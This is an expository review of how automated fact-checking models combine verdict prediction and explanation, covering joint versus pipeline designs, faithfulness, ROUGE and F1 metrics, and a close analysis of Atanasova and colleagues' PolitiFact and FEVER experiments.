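# Joint, explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain models in automated fact-checking: the evidence on accuracy and explanation quality

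## Background: how a fact-checking model can combine a verdict and an explanation

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether claims are true. A survey of the field, *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024), divides the work into four stages: detecting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting whether the claim is true, and justifying the prediction. Designers can combine the last two stages in several ways, and the choice might affect the system's accuracy, the quality of its explanations, or both.

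Those two stages take a claim and some evidence and produce a verdict and an explanation. The verdict is a label such as supported, refuted or half-true, and the explanation is the text offered as the reason for it. Many papers call these the "veracity label" and the "justification". Systems built on large language models keep the same outline. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the model takes the claim, a list of smaller claims split off from it and a summary of the evidence, and returns a justification and a verdict together. The formula does not specify which of the two the model writes first.

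*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators created the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled each one supported, refuted or not enough info. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justify the label. One refuted claim is "San Francisco Bay Area contains zero towns". *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) prints it beside a passage that names San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, mentions nine counties, and then says the area "contained many cities, towns, airports" and parks.

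### Selected and free-text explanations

An explanation of that verdict could be a piece of the passage, such as "contained many cities, towns", or a new sentence, such as "The Bay Area has many towns, so the claim is false." Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, call the copied kind highlights and the newly written kind free-text explanations. Their third class, structured explanations, covers things like chains of facts. Highlights are also called rationales, a term some researchers avoid because it suggests human-like intent.

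A rationale should be short, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the verdict follows from it without the rest of the passage. It is comprehensive if it also includes all the evidence for the verdict. The four words above are sufficient to refute the claim, but they would not be comprehensive if another sentence of the passage also mentioned towns. Free text can add knowledge that the passage lacks and connect facts that are far apart, but unlike copied words, it can also misstate the passage. Copied words can still mislead by omission.

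FEVER provides only selected sentences as evidence, so work on free-text explanations needs other data. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected PUBHEALTH, a set of 11,832 health claims from fact-checking and news sites, labelled true, false, mixture or unproven. Each claim comes with an explanation written by a journalist, but for ordinary news stories this text summarises the article rather than arguing for a verdict.

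*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) pairs each of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations with questions, answers from the web and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Annotators who had not seen the original fact-check wrote a justification for each verdict using only the question-answer pairs. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset's creators also released about 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that search offline.

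### Four arrangements

Eldifrawi and colleagues sort existing systems into four pipelines, according to how the verdict stage connects to the explanation stage.

In a **separate** design, one model takes the Bay Area claim and passage and outputs "refuted". Another takes the same text and produces an explanation without seeing the verdict. Errors are easy to trace. But if the verdict model wrongly outputs "supported", the explanation model may still pick out the words about towns, and the reader gets a verdict and an explanation that contradict each other.

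In the **joint** design, a single model produces both the verdict and the explanation. Training it to find the words about towns also changes the internal representation from which it computes "refuted".

An explain-then-predict model produces the explanation first and computes the verdict from it, with or without splitting the claim into parts. The survey describes a type that does split the claim, which it calls a "reasoner". It checks each part against the evidence and accepts the claim only if every part holds. The Bay Area claim has one part, the number of towns, which fails the check, so the verdict is "refuted".

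In the predict-then-explain approach, also called post-hoc explanation, the system first predicts the verdict, here "refuted". It then passes that verdict, the claim and the passage to a component that writes the explanation. This makes the two outputs less likely to contradict each other, but the explanation agrees with the verdict whether or not the verdict is correct. If the system had predicted "supported", the second component would have had to use something in the passage, perhaps the list of counties, to make zero towns sound right.

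Experimenters often compare these designs with a full-input baseline, a model that predicts the verdict from all the text and explains nothing.

### Three choices inside the word "joint"

The survey's four categories are a useful starting point, but some systems fit more than one. ExPred, the system of Zhang and colleagues, trains verdict and explanation together and then passes the selected words to a second verdict model, so it is both joint and explanation-first. The survey lists Atanasova and colleagues (2020), who worked with articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, under both the separate and the joint pipeline. The categories are hard to apply because "joint" can describe three different aspects of a system.

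One is whether the parts learn together. In joint training, a single model (or a shared set of layers) learns from a verdict loss and an explanation loss at the same time, a loss being the number that training tries to reduce. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

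where the task loss measures errors in the label, the LM loss measures errors in the words of the explanation, and α sets the balance. Their model gets one extra word at the start of its input, which tells it whether to produce a label or an explanation. So the two tasks share every parameter, and yet the model never receives its own explanation as input when it produces the label.

Designs also differ in what the verdict component receives. It can take the claim and the passage, both of these plus the explanation, or the claim and the explanation without the rest of the passage. The last design is a strict explain-then-predict pipeline.

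Models also differ in whether they write the verdict or the explanation first. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compares two kinds of prompt for the same language model. The worked examples put the explanation before the label in one kind and after it in the other. The model's training is the same in both conditions. When the label comes first and the model always chooses its most probable next word, the explanation it then writes cannot affect the label, although the explanations in the worked examples still can.

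Common designs combine these choices as follows.

| Design | Parts trained together? | Verdict component receives | Output order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models | No | Claim and passage | None fixed |
| Shared layers, two output heads | Yes | Claim and passage | None fixed |
| One text generator, explanation first | Usually | Claim, passage and explanation | Explanation, verdict |
| One text generator, verdict first | Usually | Claim and passage | Verdict, explanation |
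| Strict pipeline | Often not | Claim and explanation | Explanation, verdict |
| Post-hoc explainer | Usually not | Claim and passage | Verdict, explanation |

Hase and colleagues also built a design that writes one explanation for every possible label, then scores each label together with its own explanation. For the Bay Area claim, it would write a case for "supported" and a case for "refuted" before choosing a label. The design fits none of the table's rows because each explanation depends on a label, but the system writes it before settling on one.

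An experiment that compares a joint model with a pipeline may change all three things at once. If the joint model does better, the reader cannot tell whether shared training helped or the pipeline did worse because its verdict component received less text.

### Why order should not matter, and how it can

Write x for the claim and passage together, y for the verdict and e for the explanation. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to write the probability of a verdict and an explanation together:

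$$p(y,e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,e) = p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid x,y)$$

The middle expression describes a model that explains first, and the one on the right describes a model that gives the verdict first. The two expressions are equal, but *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022) notes that this holds for the true conditional probabilities, which a trained model only estimates.

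Some invented numbers for the Bay Area claim make this concrete. Suppose the model has three candidate explanations.

| Explanation | Probability of this explanation | Probability of "refuted" given it | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mention of nine counties | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| "contained many cities, towns" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| "smaller urban and rural areas" | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

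The products add up to 0.70, the overall probability of "refuted". If the model explains first, it writes the words about towns with probability 0.35 and then "refuted" with probability 0.90, so the probability of both is 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. If it gives the verdict first, it writes "refuted" with probability 0.70 and then those words with probability 0.315 / 0.70 = 0.45, so the probability of both is still 0.315. If the model samples its outputs from these probabilities, 70% of its verdicts will be "refuted" in either order.

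Decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into output, can make the two orders give different verdicts. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable option at each step (for simplicity, a step here is a whole explanation or a whole verdict). If it explains first, it picks the counties explanation, which has a probability of 0.40, and then the verdict "supported", which has a probability of 0.60 given that explanation. If it gives the verdict first, it picks "refuted", which has a probability of 0.70. The verdicts are opposite even though the probabilities are the same, because the explanation-first run used only one explanation and ignored the others, which together had 60% of the probability.

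The other two places where order can have an effect are approximation and training. A real model may estimate p(y | x, e) well and p(y | x) badly, for example if the verdict takes several steps of reasoning that the explanation spells out. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that any fixed word order gives the same theoretical score if the model captures the conditional probabilities accurately, but that a model trained in one order does not explicitly learn the conditional probabilities of another. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when two otherwise identical models learn the same text forwards and backwards and end up with different losses, the gap reflects a difference in the distributions they learned. *Order Matters* (2015) reports that output order plays a key role in whether training succeeds, even for models that could in principle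 handle any order.

So if an experiment finds that explaining first raises accuracy, the chain rule cannot be the reason.

### What a strict pipeline leaves out

A strict pipeline makes a further change, and this one matters even for an ideal model. Its verdict component computes p(y | e) in place of p(y | x, e). In fact-checking that shorthand needs some care, because x contains both the claim c and the passage d, and the component must keep the claim. The words "contained many cities, towns" refute the claim that the Bay Area has zero towns and support the claim that it has several. Written out, the change is

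$$p(y \mid c,d,e) \;\longrightarrow\; p(y \mid c,e)$$

The two sides are equal only if the passage adds nothing about the verdict once the claim and the explanation are known. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) calls this the sufficiency assumption. It looks safe when the explanation is "contained many cities, towns", but not when it is "smaller urban and rural areas", since a reader would want the later sentence to know whether those areas include towns. Removing the passage can reduce an ideal verdict model's accuracy but never improve it. A real model might become more accurate, because the discarded text can no longer distract it.

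Wiegreffe and colleagues raise another difficulty. To choose words that justify a verdict, the explanation component must first implicitly predict that verdict. If it was trained without verdict labels, it may predict poorly, and its errors then carry over to the verdict component.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

People judge an explanation by its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to a human reader, and its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because the user believes it.

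Suppose a model has learned to output "refuted" whenever a claim contains "zero" or "not". (A model could learn this shortcut from human-written claims. Thorne and colleagues found in trials that most of their annotators struggled to write negations beyond adding "not", and redesigned the interface to discourage it.) A second component, trained on human explanations, then picks out the words about towns. The verdict is correct and the explanation is plausible, but the passage had no influence on the verdict. An explanation can be plausible even when the verdict is wrong, because *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes the model's prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct.

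Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. Two common ones, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that select rationales. Its version of FEVER keeps only the supported and refuted claims. Suppose a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.95 on the full text. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability to 0.40, the comprehensiveness score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. A high score suggests that the deleted words mattered. If the probability is 0.90 when the model sees only the rationale, the sufficiency score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. For sufficiency, a low score is better.

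A strict pipeline guarantees faithfulness only for the component that gives the verdict, which sees just the claim and the explanation. The component that selects the explanation's words sees the whole passage, so it could in principle decide the verdict itself and pass it on as a code, such as a comma for "refuted" and a full stop for "supported". Such a system could be very accurate even though its explanations were worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and want faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged present or absent. The problem remains open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same kind of explanation.

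### Scoring verdicts and explanations

Verdict scores are usually based on precision and recall. For the label "refuted", precision (P) is the share of the model's "refuted" verdicts that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of truly refuted claims that it finds. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

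If a model checks ten claims, eight refuted and two supported, and its only error is to label one supported claim "refuted", its accuracy is 0.90. For "refuted", precision is 8/9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.94. For "supported", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. Macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.80. A model that labeled every claim "refuted" would still have an accuracy of 0.80, but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

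Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the name macro F1. It averages precision and recall over the labels and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.84 in the example above. The two formulas' scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the second formula is harder to interpret because its result does not break down into a score per label. Small differences in macro F1 between papers mean little unless both papers used the same formula.

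Token F1 applies the same arithmetic to the words of a rationale. Suppose an annotator marked "contained many cities, towns" and the model selected "the nine-county bay area contained many cities". Three of the model's seven words match three of the annotator's four, so precision is 0.43, recall is 0.75 and token F1 is 0.55. The model missed "towns", the word the whole claim depends on, but the score would be the same if it had missed "contained" instead.

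Free-text explanations are usually scored with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "The Bay Area has many towns" and the model's explanation is "The Bay Area has no towns". Five of the six words match in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.83, and three of the five word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.60, even though the explanation is false. "Numerous municipalities lie in the region" is true but scores only 0.17 on ROUGE-1, because "the" is the only word it shares with the reference.

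Wiegreffe and colleagues left out BLEU, a similar overlap score, arguing that such metrics measure neither plausibility nor faithfulness and that one verdict can have many valid explanations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used word matching to score retrieved evidence for AVeriTeC, but chose METEOR over ROUGE because METEOR is known to agree well with human judgements of similarity.

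## Training verdict and explanation together on PolitiFact articles: Atanasova and colleagues, 2020

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained one model to produce both a verdict and an explanation, and compared it with two separate models, one for each task. They knew of no earlier joint model for this. The joint model was better at predicting verdicts. Its explanations scored worse on ROUGE, but human readers mostly preferred them. All of these differences were small.

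### The articles and the oracle sentences

The claims come from PolitiFact, where journalists rate political statements as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or pants on fire. Each rating comes with a long article, which often ends with a short summary of the reasons. In 2018 Tariq Alhindi and colleagues collected these summaries for 12,836 statements in a dataset called LIAR-PLUS. They deleted any summary sentence containing the verdict or a similar word, so that a classifier couldn't take the answer directly from the text.

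Atanasova and colleagues used the summary as the human explanation that a model should imitate, and the rest of the article as the model's evidence. They dropped articles with fewer than three sentences, which left 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for validation and 1,255 for testing. The articles average 39 sentences and 904 words, and the summaries average four sentences and 89 words.

One claim in the data is that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The article lists fourteen marine blowouts between 1969 and 2007, and cites three scientists who told PolitiFact that a spill's impact has little to do with its volume. According to the summary, the country's largest blowout did happen in 1969, but it shouldn't be called the last major spill because far smaller ones have been devastating. PolitiFact rated the claim half true.

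Both the joint model and the separate explanation model copy whole sentences from the article. The journalist wrote the summary from scratch, so the data contains no labels for which sentences to copy. To create them, Atanasova and colleagues greedily picked, for each claim, the four article sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 with the summary, and called these the oracle sentences. In training, oracle sentences have the label 1 and all others have the label 0.

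The models therefore learn to find sentences that share wording with the summary, which is not quite the same as finding the reasons for the verdict. Over 70% of a summary's words also occur in the article, but far fewer of its word pairs do. Even the oracle sentences reach a ROUGE-2 of only 22.23 on the test claims, which is roughly the highest score possible for any system that copies four sentences.

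Some LIAR-PLUS articles also have no summary section, so the dataset uses the last five sentences of the body instead. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), who point this out in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, compared these substitutes with the real summaries, judged them too poor to use and removed them. Their cleaned dataset has 6,451 claims, about half as many as LIAR-PLUS. Atanasova and colleagues trained and tested on the uncleaned version.

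### Two separate models and a joint one

All the models start from DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's context.

For the separate explanation model, Atanasova and colleagues put a marker token before every sentence of the article. The vector at each marker represents the sentence that follows. A layer of 100 units and an output layer turn each vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the four sentences with the highest scores become the explanation. The separate verdict model has a single marker, placed before the claim. It passes the vector at that marker through a layer of 150 units and outputs a probability for each of the six verdicts.

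DistilBERT can only read 512 tokens at once, so the group fed it the text in overlapping windows of 300 tokens and averaged the vectors where windows overlapped. They capped the input at 1,200 tokens. Russo and colleagues later used a different tokeniser and found that PolitiFact articles averaged about 1,130 tokens, so the cap probably cut off the ends of many long articles.

The joint model has a single DistilBERT for both tasks. On top of it sits a cross-stitch layer, a component from earlier work on multi-task learning that lets each task borrow from the other's internal representation. Let h_E be a hidden vector for the explanation task and h_F one for the fact-checking (verdict) task. The layer replaces them with two mixtures:

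$$\tilde{h}_E^i = \alpha_{EE}\,h_E^i + \alpha_{EF}\,h_F^j$$

and

$$\tilde{h}_F^j = \alpha_{FE}\,h_E^i + \alpha_{FF}\,h_F^j$$

The model learns the α values during training. If α_FE is 0, the new verdict vector contains nothing from the explanation task's vector. If α_FE is 0.2 and α_FF is 0.8, it is one fifth explanation features and four fifths verdict features. Each task has two such vectors, one for task-specific information and one for information both tasks can use, and the indices i and j tell them apart. The model then uses another set of learned weights, β, to merge a task's two mixtures into one vector, from which it computes the sentence scores or the verdict.

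Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MT} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_E + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

where the first loss measures errors in choosing sentences and the second measures errors in the verdict. The weights look lopsided, but they mostly compensate for a difference in scale. A rough calculation shows this. A model that knew only that about 4 in 39 sentences are oracle sentences would have an average loss of 0.33 per sentence, and a model that guessed evenly among six verdicts would have a loss of 1.79. After weighting, these become 0.30 and 0.18. Atanasova and colleagues tried several weightings and found that the best ones brought the two losses to roughly the same scale.

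The joint model predicts the verdict without reading the selected explanation. It outputs the sentence scores and the verdict separately, so replacing the four chosen sentences with four others would not change the verdict. The explanation task can affect the verdict only through the shared DistilBERT and the mixed vectors. The experiment therefore compares joint training with separate training, and the verdict component reads the same text in both cases. It does not test explain-then-predict, which Camburu and colleagues had tried in 2018 on a different task, where it produced better explanations but less accurate labels.

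The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of joint training. Compared with the separate verdict model, the joint model has extra mixing layers, 100 units per hidden vector instead of 150, and a dropout rate of 0.15 instead of 0.1 (dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting). The group also chose which saved version of a model to keep by its ROUGE-2 score on the validation claims, so they selected the joint model for its explanations, regardless of its verdict accuracy. If anything, this put the joint model at a disadvantage on verdicts.

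### Verdict scores

Atanasova and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro F1 over the six labels. As a baseline, they quote the score of a 2017 model by William Yang Wang, which used the claim and its metadata but not the article. They also trained their separate verdict model on two other inputs, the oracle sentences and the human summary.

| What the verdict model reads | Training | Macro F1 on test claims |
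| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim and metadata (Wang's model) | Verdict only | 0.274 |
| Claim and four oracle sentences | Verdict only | 0.300 |
| Claim and article | Verdict only | 0.313 |
| Claim and article | Joint | 0.323 |
| Claim and human summary | Verdict only | 0.443 |

Joint training raised macro F1 by one point, from 0.313 to 0.323. On the validation claims, it raised macro F1 by 0.8 points, from 0.313 to 0.321 (Atanasova, 2022, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper). The group reported one score per model, without repeated runs or a significance test.

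A gain of this size could easily be chance. If macro F1 behaved like accuracy, one point would be about 13 of the 1,255 test claims. Suppose that exactly one of the two models was right on 250 of those claims (an assumed figure, but a plausible one for models that are each right about a third of the time). Chance alone would then typically give one model or the other a lead of about 16 claims. This estimate leaves out the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

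The group thinks the joint model did better because learning to pick out oracle sentences taught it which parts of the article are close to the human explanation, which helped it choose the right evidence for the verdict. This is plausible, but the additional layers or the higher dropout might also have helped, as might almost any second task that kept the model from overfitting 10,146 examples. The group would have needed a control, such as a joint model trained to pick random sentences, to separate these effects.

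The test with oracle sentences is the closest this experiment comes to a strict pipeline, because the verdict model reads only the claim and four sentences from the article that match the human summary about as closely as any four can. The model scored 0.300, against 0.313 with the whole article. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the oracle sentences leave out information that matters for the verdict, but the difference is about as small as the gain from joint training and just as doubtful.

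The jump to 0.443 with the human summary is much too large to be noise. A summary is short, and its author has already weighed the evidence. It often reveals the verdict too, even after sentences with label words are deleted. The summary for the oil spill claim ends with the remark that singling out the 1969 blowout "makes no sense", and in another the writer accuses a politician of "cherry-picking". A working system could not have this text as input, because someone must know the verdict before writing it.

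A similar worry applies to the article itself, because a journalist has already found the sources, interviewed the experts and laid out the argument, leaving only the summary to be written. A system checking a new claim has none of this. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can condense a finished fact-check. Atanasova and colleagues name generating explanations from web evidence as the obvious next step, and later systems did this.

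### ROUGE and human readers disagree

Joint training slightly lowered the explanations' ROUGE scores. ROUGE-2 fell from 13.51 for the separate model to 12.90 for the joint model, ROUGE-1 from 35.70 to 35.13, and ROUGE-L from 31.58 to 30.93. A baseline that copies the article's first four sentences did far worse than both models, scoring 6.96 on ROUGE-2.

Atanasova and colleagues had expected the verdict task to help the explanations. They suggest that the joint model began to favour sentences that matter for the verdict, which do not always share wording with the summary. If so, the explanations might have improved even though their ROUGE scores fell. Another possibility is that the two tasks competed for the same parameters, which made the explanations worse. ROUGE scores could fall in either case, so the group had human readers judge the explanations.

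Three annotators ranked the human summary, the separate model's explanation and the joint model's explanation for each of 40 test claims, from 1 (best) to 3, with ties allowed. They saw the three texts in shuffled order and were not told where each came from. The table gives the average ranks and Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

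| Criterion | Human summary | Separate model | Joint model | Agreement (α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the important points | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| No redundant information | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| No contradictory information | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

The joint model's explanations did better than the separate model's on coverage and overall quality, and slightly worse on redundancy and contradiction. The coverage result is the most convincing of the four because all three annotators ranked the joint model ahead. On overall quality, two annotators preferred the joint model by about 0.2 ranks each, while the third slightly preferred the separate model (average rank 1.76 against 1.82).

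Agreement between annotators was low throughout. The highest α was 0.32, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Atanasova and colleagues point out that with only three ranks, a difference of one rank can lower agreement a lot, and that some annotators give ties more readily than others. They also suggest that the task may be too hard for people. In her thesis, Atanasova says more generally that human studies of explanations often have low agreement, because the instructions can be subjective and annotators end up rating how appealing an explanation is.

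The contradiction row should not count as evidence because its α is negative. One annotator gave the human summaries an average rank of 2.18 on this criterion, while the other two gave them 1.13 and 1.03. The wording of the instructions may have caused this disagreement. An explanation was supposed to contain nothing contradictory to "the claim and the fact check", but a good explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim.

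In another test, two annotators read each explanation and tried to work out the verdict from it. They could answer that it did not give enough information. The annotators struggled to tell the six labels apart, so Atanasova and colleagues concentrate on the results for a choice between true and false.

| Outcome | Human summary | Separate model | Joint model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both annotators gave the correct label | 0.403 | 0.237 | 0.300 |
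| Both found the information insufficient | 0.065 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Both gave the same wrong label | 0.064 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| The annotators disagreed | 0.468 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

The joint model's explanations led both annotators to the correct label 30.0% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the other model. These percentages fit a total of 80 explanations per model, which would make the difference 24 explanations against 19. In a standard two-proportion test on these inferred counts, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With all six labels, the gap shrinks to about 13 explanations against 11.

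Both human tests weakly favour the joint model, but they measure only what readers get from an explanation. The labelling test counts an answer as correct if it matches PolitiFact's rating, whatever verdict the joint model gave. The model's macro F1 of 0.323 suggests that its verdict is wrong for most claims, so a user would often see an explanation next to a verdict that it does not support. Atanasova and colleagues did not test faithfulness or measure how often the explanation and verdict conflict.

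### A claim about mortgage defaults

In a Senate debate in October 2010, Marco Rubio said that over half of more than 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. (A modification changes the terms of a loan to help the borrower keep the house.) Sherman (2010) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Rubio claims that among more than 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications*. A government report showed that 1,369,414 trial modifications had started and that 699,924 of them, or 51%, had been cancelled. But a Treasury spokesman told PolitiFact that the most common reason for cancellation was missing paperwork, followed by default. Sherman rated the claim half true because Rubio was right about the proportion but wrong about the reason.

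Atanasova and colleagues use this claim to show how ROUGE can mislead. The human summary in their data has two sentences, a question about how Rubio did on the numbers and a restatement of what he said. Neither gives a reason for the verdict.

The dataset kept only the first two of the five sentences in the last paragraph of Sherman's article. The missing three contain the whole explanation, which is that nearly 700,000 modifications had been cancelled, that Rubio was correct on "over half" but wrong to call them all defaults, and that default was only the second most common reason. The last of these sentences includes the words "Half True", so the filter for label words would have deleted it. It is less clear why the other two are missing. The article has no separate summary section, so its summary in the dataset appears to be one of the artificial five-sentence summaries that Russo and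 colleagues discarded.

The separate model's explanation consists almost entirely of what Rubio said. It quotes his claim, paraphrases it, and adds that there have been 500,000 permanent modifications. The joint model's explanation also quotes and paraphrases the claim, but then adds two facts from the government report that let a reader check part of the claim: most of the permanent modifications survived, and 699,924 trials, slightly more than half, had been cancelled.

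ROUGE-2 nonetheless favours the separate model. By a hand count, each explanation shares exactly 11 word pairs with the human summary, and all 11 come from the same quotation of Rubio. Splitting numbers and hyphenated words into their parts, the summary has 43 word pairs, the separate model's explanation 38 and the joint model's 58. The scores are then

$$F1_{\text{separate}} = \frac{2 \times 11}{43 + 38} = 0.27, \qquad F1_{\text{joint}} = \frac{2 \times 11}{43 + 58} = 0.22$$

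The joint model loses five points purely because its explanation is longer, and the added length includes the only useful numbers in either text.

Russo and colleagues found that this kind of overlap is common in PolitiFact summaries. In their cleaned data, about 65% of a claim's wording reappears in the summary, mostly in the first sentence. They note that a system could output "It is not true that", followed by the claim, and get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything.

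The joint model's explanation is still not good. Neither model selected the sentence in which Sherman points out that the government's chart lists cancellations, not defaults, although the verdict depends on that distinction. Someone who read only the joint model's explanation would see that slightly more than half the trials had been cancelled, and might well conclude that Rubio was right. Atanasova and colleagues correctly call this explanation more beneficial for the fact-check than the separate model's, but the separate model's explains hardly anything.

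In the group's other example, the more useful explanation also had the higher ROUGE scores. The claim was that the Wisconsin congresswoman Gwen Moore was the state's most absent member of Congress and had missed nearly 17% of votes in one quarter. The joint model picked a sentence confirming that Moore had missed the most votes in the state's delegation that quarter, and another giving the lower figure of 6.98% for the full session. The separate model picked a sentence that is only a question about whether Moore is the most absent member. The joint model's explanation scored higher because the human summary contained the actual reasons.

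The same problem occurs outside fact-checking. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text metrics, cites a 2008 study that found a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of meeting summaries. For this reason, newer work on explaining verdicts often adds human ratings. In *From Fragments to Facts* (2025), on Hindi news, annotators score each explanation from 0 to 5 on four criteria, including how well it captures the reasoning in the fact-checkers' own explanation. That last criterion would not have helped with the mortgage claim, because the reference contained no reasoning.

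### Training the explanation to match the verdict

The same group later tried to fix some of these problems. Copied sentences often read badly side by side, so one follow-up project, described in Atanasova's thesis, reorders, deletes, inserts and paraphrases phrases to make the explanation more fluent. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) changed the joint model itself, adding training signals that reward an explanation for its connection to the model's verdict. They tested the model on ERASER's version of FEVER, which needs no ROUGE-based oracle because annotators have marked the evidence sentences directly.

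The new model, built on BERT, scores every sentence of the passage and then multiplies its initial verdict scores by the sentence scores. The explanation therefore feeds into the verdict, unlike in the 2020 model. The group writes the design as

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid e)$$

which is the formula for a strict pipeline. The network does not quite fit it, because BERT has read the claim and the whole passage before it produces the initial verdict scores. The verdict can still draw on sentences outside the explanation.

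The additional signals reward three properties.

- **Faithfulness.** The training procedure samples a set of sentences according to their scores, then runs the model on only those sentences and again on only the remaining ones. The reward is higher if the selected sentences lead to the original verdict and the remaining ones do not. A penalty discourages selecting too many or too few.
- **Data consistency.** The procedure hides a few random words of the input (ten for FEVER) and penalises the model if its sentence scores change much.
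- **Confidence indication.** A small additional layer tries to predict the model's confidence in its verdict from the highest, lowest and average sentence scores and their spread. The penalty is the size of its error.

Unlike in 2020, the group trained each version with three random seeds. The table shows the average scores on FEVER, in percent. The explanation score measures agreement with the sentences human annotators marked. The full-input baseline and the pipeline come from other groups. The pipeline's verdict component reads one selected sentence instead of the passage.

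| Model | Verdict F1 | Explanation F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-input baseline | 90.2 | None |
| Strict pipeline | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Joint model | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| Joint, with data consistency | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Joint, with faithfulness | 89.5 | 93.3 |
| Joint, with confidence indication | 87.9 | 93.8 |
| Joint, with all three signals | 89.6 | 94.3 |

The plain joint model was 0.9 points less accurate than the baseline that explains nothing. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 points for both, so this may be a small real loss or no difference, but it is certainly not a gain. On the paper's other two datasets, the joint model scored 3.7 points higher than the full-input baseline on MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions, and 2.7 points lower on film reviews. The group did not train a separate verdict model of its own here, so these figures cannot confirm or refute the one-point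 gain from 2020. But if scores on FEVER vary by 0.4 points between seeds with almost 98,000 training claims, scores on LIAR-PLUS, with a tenth as many claims and six labels, could easily vary by more.

Atanasova and colleagues cite their 2020 paper as evidence that joint training improves both verdict prediction and explanation. For explanations, that is true only if one trusts the human rankings over the ROUGE scores.

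When the group trained the model without the evidence sentences that human annotators had marked, its explanation F1 fell from 93.9 to 56.1. Adding all three signals raised it only to 57.3, so they did not make up for the missing annotation.

The faithfulness signal did change the explanations. With ordinary joint training, the selected sentence alone led to the same verdict as the full passage for 85.1% of claims, and adding the faithfulness signal raised this to 97.4%. Without the signal, the model could still give an irrelevant explanation for a correct, confident verdict. For example, both versions of the model refuted with 99% confidence the false claim that the actress Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in the film *Vampire Academy*. The plain joint model selected a sentence with Deutch's full name, date of birth and profession as its explanation, while the model trained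 with the faithfulness signal selected the sentence that names the role.

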